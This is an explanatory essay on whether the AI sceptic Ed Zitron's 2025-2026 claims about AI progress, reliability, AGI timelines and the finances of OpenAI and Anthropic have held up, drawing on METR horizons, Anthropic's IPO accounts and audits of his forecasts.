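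A model with a 27-hour horizon fails about half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours. The figure does not mean that the model works unattended for that long, or that it can be trusted with a job of that length. If we assume for simplicity that a fatal mistake is equally likely in every hour's worth of work, the model would succeed 90 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about four hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. For anyone who needs 99 percent reliability, "small units of work" is a reasonable description of what such a model can do alone.

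Luu, who thinks Zitron is plainly wrong about progress, does not consider METR's measure meaningful and prefers to rely on general impressions. But the results on freelance projects and mathematics also show progress, and they do not depend on METR's method. Todd's review also suggests that Zitron was looking for exaggeration in the wrong place. Todd finds that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had expected much too little from AI, and AI experts had also been too cautious. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd scored near-term forecasts of what AI could do, so his results do not vindicate anyone's date for AGI.

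### What Zitron now concedes

By August 2026, Zitron was describing LLMs as an interesting technology that could do "more" than before and was useful for "speeding up small units of work." He wrote that the only real use he had found for them himself was pasting in a crash log, three or four times, to find out what had gone wrong. He wrote that he would never trust them with anything critical or with his personal data because they don't get things right every time.

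This position is easier to defend than the one he took in 2025. He now accepts that the tools work but questions whether users can rely on them, and the evidence still supports him on reliability. But this is no longer an argument that AGI is out of reach, because no human worker gets things right every time either.

When readers told Zitron to imagine what AI could do in a year, he replied that he had and that the answer was "the same thing, I guess?" Alpöge released the Riemann proof less than three months later. Zitron might answer that the proof has no practical use, as he suggested in 2025 about OpenAI's gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad. That would be fair in an argument about what AI is worth to a business, but AGI is a question of ability.

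### What still favours doubt

Even the best-scoring agent on the Remote Labor Index falls short of a professional on nearly six projects in ten. The client cannot know in advance which ones, so somebody competent has to check them all. Freelance projects are only a part of paid work, and a system that does worse than professionals on most of them does not yet meet OpenAI's charter definition of AGI.

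Progress is also uneven within a single field. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) recalls LLMs as toys in 2024 and astonishing by early 2026. AI can now often do in minutes what used to take dynomight hours. But dynomight estimates the overall productivity gain at only about 50 percent, because mathematics also involves thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising the result until it is clear, and AI is still bad at some parts of the job.

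Weak learning after training may be a deeper problem. A model's internal settings normally stay fixed once developers finish training it. It can use whatever is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, but it does not build up skill over months as a new employee does. *What Is Code Review For?*, an essay by a programmer, argues that keeping a growing file of instructions as a "memory" does not solve this, and "probably never will," because models handle very long texts poorly. In the writer's experience, a person who catches an LLM's mistake has to add an automatic test for it, because telling the model will not stop it from making the same mistake again.

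Neither the freelance projects nor METR's tasks measure this weakness well, since an agent can do well on them without remembering anything from one task to the next. Rising scores are therefore compatible with Zitron's complaint that LLMs do not learn. His further claim that they never will is harder to defend. Developers already retrain models on new material, and nothing in the design rules out doing so more often. But nobody has yet shown that a model can learn a job cheaply and continuously while doing it.

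### Experts on the route and the date

Some researchers who believe in AGI share Zitron's doubts about LLMs. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Ben Goertzel argued that gradually improving LLMs was not a practical way to reach human-level AGI, although they might form part of a larger system. He wrote this before the first reasoning models came out, and he has long worked on his own rival design. Yann LeCun, the Meta scientist whom Zitron cited in 2025, has argued that text is too limited a source of knowledge and that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves.

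Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as an LLM. A current agent combines a text predictor with reinforcement learning, tools, stored notes and a program that runs the whole system. If its developers add a way to learn on the job and the result is AGI, Goertzel could say he was right about LLMs alone, and the companies could say they got there by improving LLMs. That outcome would give Zitron little support, because he has argued that these companies have no route to AGI.

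Experts also differ widely on dates. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. Legg uses the phrase for AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. Two days later, in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that, before 2029, AI would rapidly improve itself until it was better than any human expert. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040.

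Legg and Erdil differ more in tone than in substance, because they are predicting different things. A machine could match a typical person at most mental tasks in 2027 and still leave much work for people in 2035. Their forecasts also allow for methods that nobody has invented yet, so they are weak evidence about LLMs in particular. Still, even Erdil's median date is only 14 years away, though that is a long time for an investor to wait.

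## Whether the companies have a business without the AGI promise

Investors do not have to wait for AGI, and talk of it matters less, if customers pay enough for what the companies already sell. OpenAI had no revenue when Altman made his "soft promise" in 2019, so AGI was all it had to offer. If AI products still earn little, Zitron is right that investors are paying for a promise. Even a company with large sales can spend more than those sales could ever repay, and then it needs investors to believe in something bigger than its current products.

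Zitron told Eric Newcomer on the Newcomer Podcast in June 2026 that there is "no ROI in AI," meaning no return on investment. His main evidence was the price of subscriptions. Business customers increasingly pay for each token, a word or piece of a word, that a model processes, while individual subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. Zitron estimates that each dollar of that fee can buy $8 to $13.50 worth of tokens. He calls this a con because customers have judged the product at a price that cannot last. He said Uber used up its annual token budget in four months and then limited its engineers to $1,500 a month.

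Newcomer, who runs an AI conference but has criticised OpenAI's valuation, replied that customers who complain about the price evidently want the product. He had reported on Uber's years of discounted rides, and Uber became profitable after the discounts ended. Zitron thought the gap between what customers paid and the value of what they used was far larger this time. Some people who paid $39 a month for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, had been using at least $1,500 worth of tokens. Both men looked forward to better evidence, because Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and would soon have to publish its accounts.

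### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its accounts on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results a week later. The figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The last row shows expenses divided by revenue.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
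|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Spending per dollar of revenue | $0.92 | $1.03 |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times what it was a year earlier. The company blamed its loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented on short contracts, which cost significantly more than long ones, and on $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

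*Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report of a much larger net loss, $104 billion over nine months. Most of that was an accounting adjustment and not money the company spent. Investors had lent Anthropic money through notes that convert into shares, and as the shares became more valuable, the company had to record a larger debt.

These accounts don't fit Zitron's estimate that Anthropic gives away ten dollars of computing for every dollar it collects. The estimate values tokens at the price Anthropic charges, which may be well above what they cost to produce, and it is based on what a heavy user can get. His claim about the second quarter is better supported. He warned in June that any profit would depend heavily on a temporary discount on computing power from Elon Musk, and the profit was gone by the next quarter.

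His doubts about Anthropic's revenue have fared worse. In the spring he asked how it could have risen from $700 million a month in December 2025 to as much as $2.5 billion in April. According to the accounts, it averaged about $3.9 billion a month from April to June. He had also tried to add up Anthropic's 2025 revenue and got a suspiciously low $3.6 billion. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Luu quotes, checked Zitron's spreadsheet and found that it left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one.

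Zitron has since told Vanity Fair that without "all of the insane financialization," language models are probably "a $30 billion-a-year industry." Nick Heer criticises this remark in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* Anthropic alone took in $33 billion in nine months. Zitron could answer that much of this money comes from customers who are caught up in the hype. Newcomer partly agrees, since he thinks companies have a reason to spend heavily on AI just to show they are keeping up.

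There is some evidence for that answer. Zitron's *Exit Liquidity* (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who finds "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech." Slok's charts show flat revenue per worker and flat profit margins at the 493 companies in the S&P 500 outside the seven technology giants. But Anthropic's sales are tiny compared with those companies' combined costs, so even if customers earned a good return on what they paid Anthropic, it would be hard to see in such charts. Slok's finding is much stronger evidence against claims that AI has already transformed the economy than against the claim that some customers get their money's worth.

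### What investors are paying for

The accounts also give Zitron some support, because they show that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, over what Rijo describes as the next two decades. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Before Anthropic published that total, Zitron counted more than $430 billion in commitments that the company could not cancel, and argued that it was no longer the company it had been in the second quarter. Anthropic expects long contracts to lower its computing costs, but it can pay for those contracts only if its sales keep growing fast.

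Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). That made the company worth roughly $1.7 trillion, or about 25 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic had just spent $1.03 for each dollar it earned, and few people would pay so much for such a company unless they expected it to change a great deal.

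Investors need not expect AGI to pay a high price for a company whose sales have grown twelvefold in a year. But Anthropic's own plans are more ambitious. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. He also thinks the filing makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. Anthropic therefore already has a product that customers pay for, but its shareholders are paying largely for what that product may become.

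Zitron goes further and says Anthropic is "intentionally misleading investors at a scale unseen in the history of IPOs." His title, *Exit Liquidity*, is a term for buyers whose money lets earlier investors sell their shares. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, existing shareholders planned to sell under 3 percent of the shares on offer. So nearly all the money would go to the company, although insiders may sell more later.

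OpenAI's finances are harder to judge. In March 2026 it said it had raised $122 billion and was earning $2 billion a month, but the monthly amount is a single figure from a funding announcement.

### From a weak business to fraud

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at The Argument, read several hundred thousand words of Zitron's work in the spring of 2026 and concluded that he had changed his argument without admitting it. In 2024, she writes, he argued that AI tools produced little value and cost a lot to build, so the companies would run out of money unless the tools improved greatly. Piper thinks that was correct. The tools then improved, and she estimates that a model as good as GPT-4 now costs about a thousandth as much to use as GPT-4 did at its release. About 30 percent of Fortune 500 companies had signed deals with a leading AI start-up.

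Piper thinks Zitron could still have argued that these sales were a fad or too small to pay for the data centres. Instead, he increasingly alleged fraud. He compared OpenAI to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and guessed that it was counting free tokens as revenue, though he wrote, "I don't have proof." She objects that such accusations support one another in a circle. Once Zitron has dismissed the revenue as fake, he can dismiss the investment plans based on it, and then treat anyone who believes the figures as complicit. Heer, in *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, calls this "much closer to conspiracy thinking" than to scepticism.

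Zitron has been inconsistent about fraud. In the Newcomer interview, he said he did not think the books were "cooked." He objected there to "run rate," which companies calculate by scaling a recent period's sales up to a full year. This figure can mislead when customers pay by use, because they may use less the next month. By October he was accusing Anthropic of deliberate deception and had titled a newsletter *Annualized Enron Rate* (2026), after the energy company that collapsed in 2001 in an accounting scandal. Piper's account is slightly oversimplified, though, because *Exit Liquidity* begins with Slok's charts, which are an ordinary economic argument.

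Piper also concedes, citing an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, that OpenAI earned money from running GPT-5 but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it. For example, if a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $3 billion more than it costs to run before its successor takes over, the company has lost $2 billion. Competition forces OpenAI and Anthropic to keep developing new models, and Piper thinks this could easily bankrupt the loser, or even both companies. Anthropic has since had one quarter in which revenue covered all its operating expenses, but one quarter is too short a record to show that the risk is gone.

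Piper estimates that American employers spend about $250 billion a year on the salaries of software engineers and testers, so tools that make them more productive have a big market. But she concedes that programming alone probably could not justify all the planned data centres if AI stops improving. The companies have a real business, but the building plans depend on better models than exist now.

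### Zitron's record as a forecaster

In September 2026 Luu, a programmer, published an audit of Zitron's forecasts. Luu asked ChatGPT to list the forecasts, without specifying right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu dropped untestable predictions and scored only those whose outcome was known.

In a November 2024 talk, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said the big technology firms were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit from $69 billion to $83 billion. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was up another 30 percent. Alphabet and Microsoft also grew. Zitron had relied on an outside estimate, which Luu considers an outlier, that Facebook was losing users.

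Zitron also said that Google's chief executive should be fired for forecasting 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot. Gemini reached 750 million. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two more items from Luu's list. Zitron thought $10 billion was an implausible price for Cursor, which makes a programming tool, but it sold for $60 billion. He also said the AI bubble would pop "no later than Q2 2026."

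Luu concludes that Zitron was "wrong on roughly everything" and that his confidence made the record worse. Someone who says an executive should lose his job over a forecast should almost never be wrong about that forecast.

ChatGPT chose the candidate predictions for the audit, Luu alone scored them, and Luu expects the post to contain several errors. Luu also left out predictions that were almost certain to come true, such as that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. That is reasonable when measuring foresight, but it removes some of what Zitron got right. Still, the examples are so far off that a few scoring errors would not make his record good.

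Zitron has conceded part of this. He told Newcomer that he "definitely flubbed" how quickly the bubble would end, and that early in 2025 he had decided to stop calling the peak. When Vanity Fair asked about his wrong predictions, he said he had learned a lot since 2024. In these answers he treats the problem as one of timing, which does not explain the errors about Meta and Gemini. In a Reddit comment that Luu reproduces, Zitron says people dislike his work for other reasons, including his emotional openness and his thoroughness. Lee's findings about the spreadsheet make the claim of thoroughness hard to accept.

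### "Fake and sucks"

A similar dispute about sceptics in general began in late 2024, when the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into those who think it "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous." He thought no evidence could persuade the first group, because its members would not admit how much the models had improved.

Dave Karpf, an academic, answered in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that this mistook critics' jokes for their arguments. He writes that a technology can do harm either by working as intended, with bad results at scale, or by not working well enough when institutions come to rely on it. His example of the second is ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to locate gunfire. Police departments spent millions on it, and a 2024 audit found that it wasted New York officers' time.

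Karpf does not mention Zitron, but his distinction fits some of what Zitron says. When Newcomer objected that AI would have to work to hurt workers, Zitron replied that it only had to give executives an excuse to fire people. Newton's label fits Zitron less well than it once did, because Zitron told Newcomer that he had never disputed that LLMs can write some code. But Newton's complaint about progress does apply to Zitron, who was still saying in January 2026 that models had barely changed in a year.

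Karpf also explains better than Zitron how AGI talk works as fundraising. Altman has promised that AI will "solve all of physics." Karpf calls such promises "load-bearing predictions" and says their purpose is to bring in money and talent. If OpenAI becomes a monopoly and physics remains unsolved, Altman will not have to give any of the money back. Karpf therefore thinks we should be less forgiving of wrong forecasts from people with more power. By that standard, Altman's errors matter more than Zitron's.

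### Zitron's own business

Zitron's critics also accuse him of a conflict of interest because his public relations clients include AI companies. According to an extract that Tsai quotes, Tommy Craggs, who wrote the WIRED profile, asked Zitron whether his attacks on the industry had cost him business, and Zitron said no. Luu takes the profile as a reason to doubt that Zitron means what he says.

The charge is weaker than it sounds, because AI clients would give Zitron a reason to be kind to the industry, and he is critical of it. The readers who pay $70 a year for his newsletter are a more plausible source of bias, since he would lose some of them if he changed his mind.

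### The market falls of autumn 2026

In June Zitron again tried to call the peak, telling Newcomer, "The top is the IPO." On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent and ended about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. It was slightly lower on December 4. If October turns out to have been the peak, Zitron will have been roughly right about the top, and his earlier deadline of mid-2026 will have been only a few months off. But the fall is much smaller than the dot-com crash, in which the Nasdaq lost nearly 80 percent.

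The AI building boom has also pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's October article *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. This means they are spending more cash than their businesses bring in and must cover the difference by using savings, borrowing or selling shares. Meta can do this while reporting large profits because companies usually spread the recorded cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it. If a company pays $10 billion for servers that will last five years, it usually records a cost of about $2 billion a year, but all $10 billion leaves its bank account at the start.

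Zitron points out that Meta plans to raise nearly $100 billion by selling shares. In June he took a similar sale by Google as a sign that lenders were running out of money, while Newcomer thought Google was just taking advantage of a high share price. Either way, companies that once paid for data centres out of profits now need investors to share their optimism. That makes the industry more fragile, as Zitron has long argued, and gives executives more reason to talk about what AI will do.

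This does not mean the technology is failing. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* reports that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Piper compares the risk to the dot-com boom, when investors were right that the internet would be important but still lost their money on companies like Pets.com. Luu similarly argues that even if OpenAI and Anthropic both became worthless, models as good as today's would still change a lot, and other companies would make the money.
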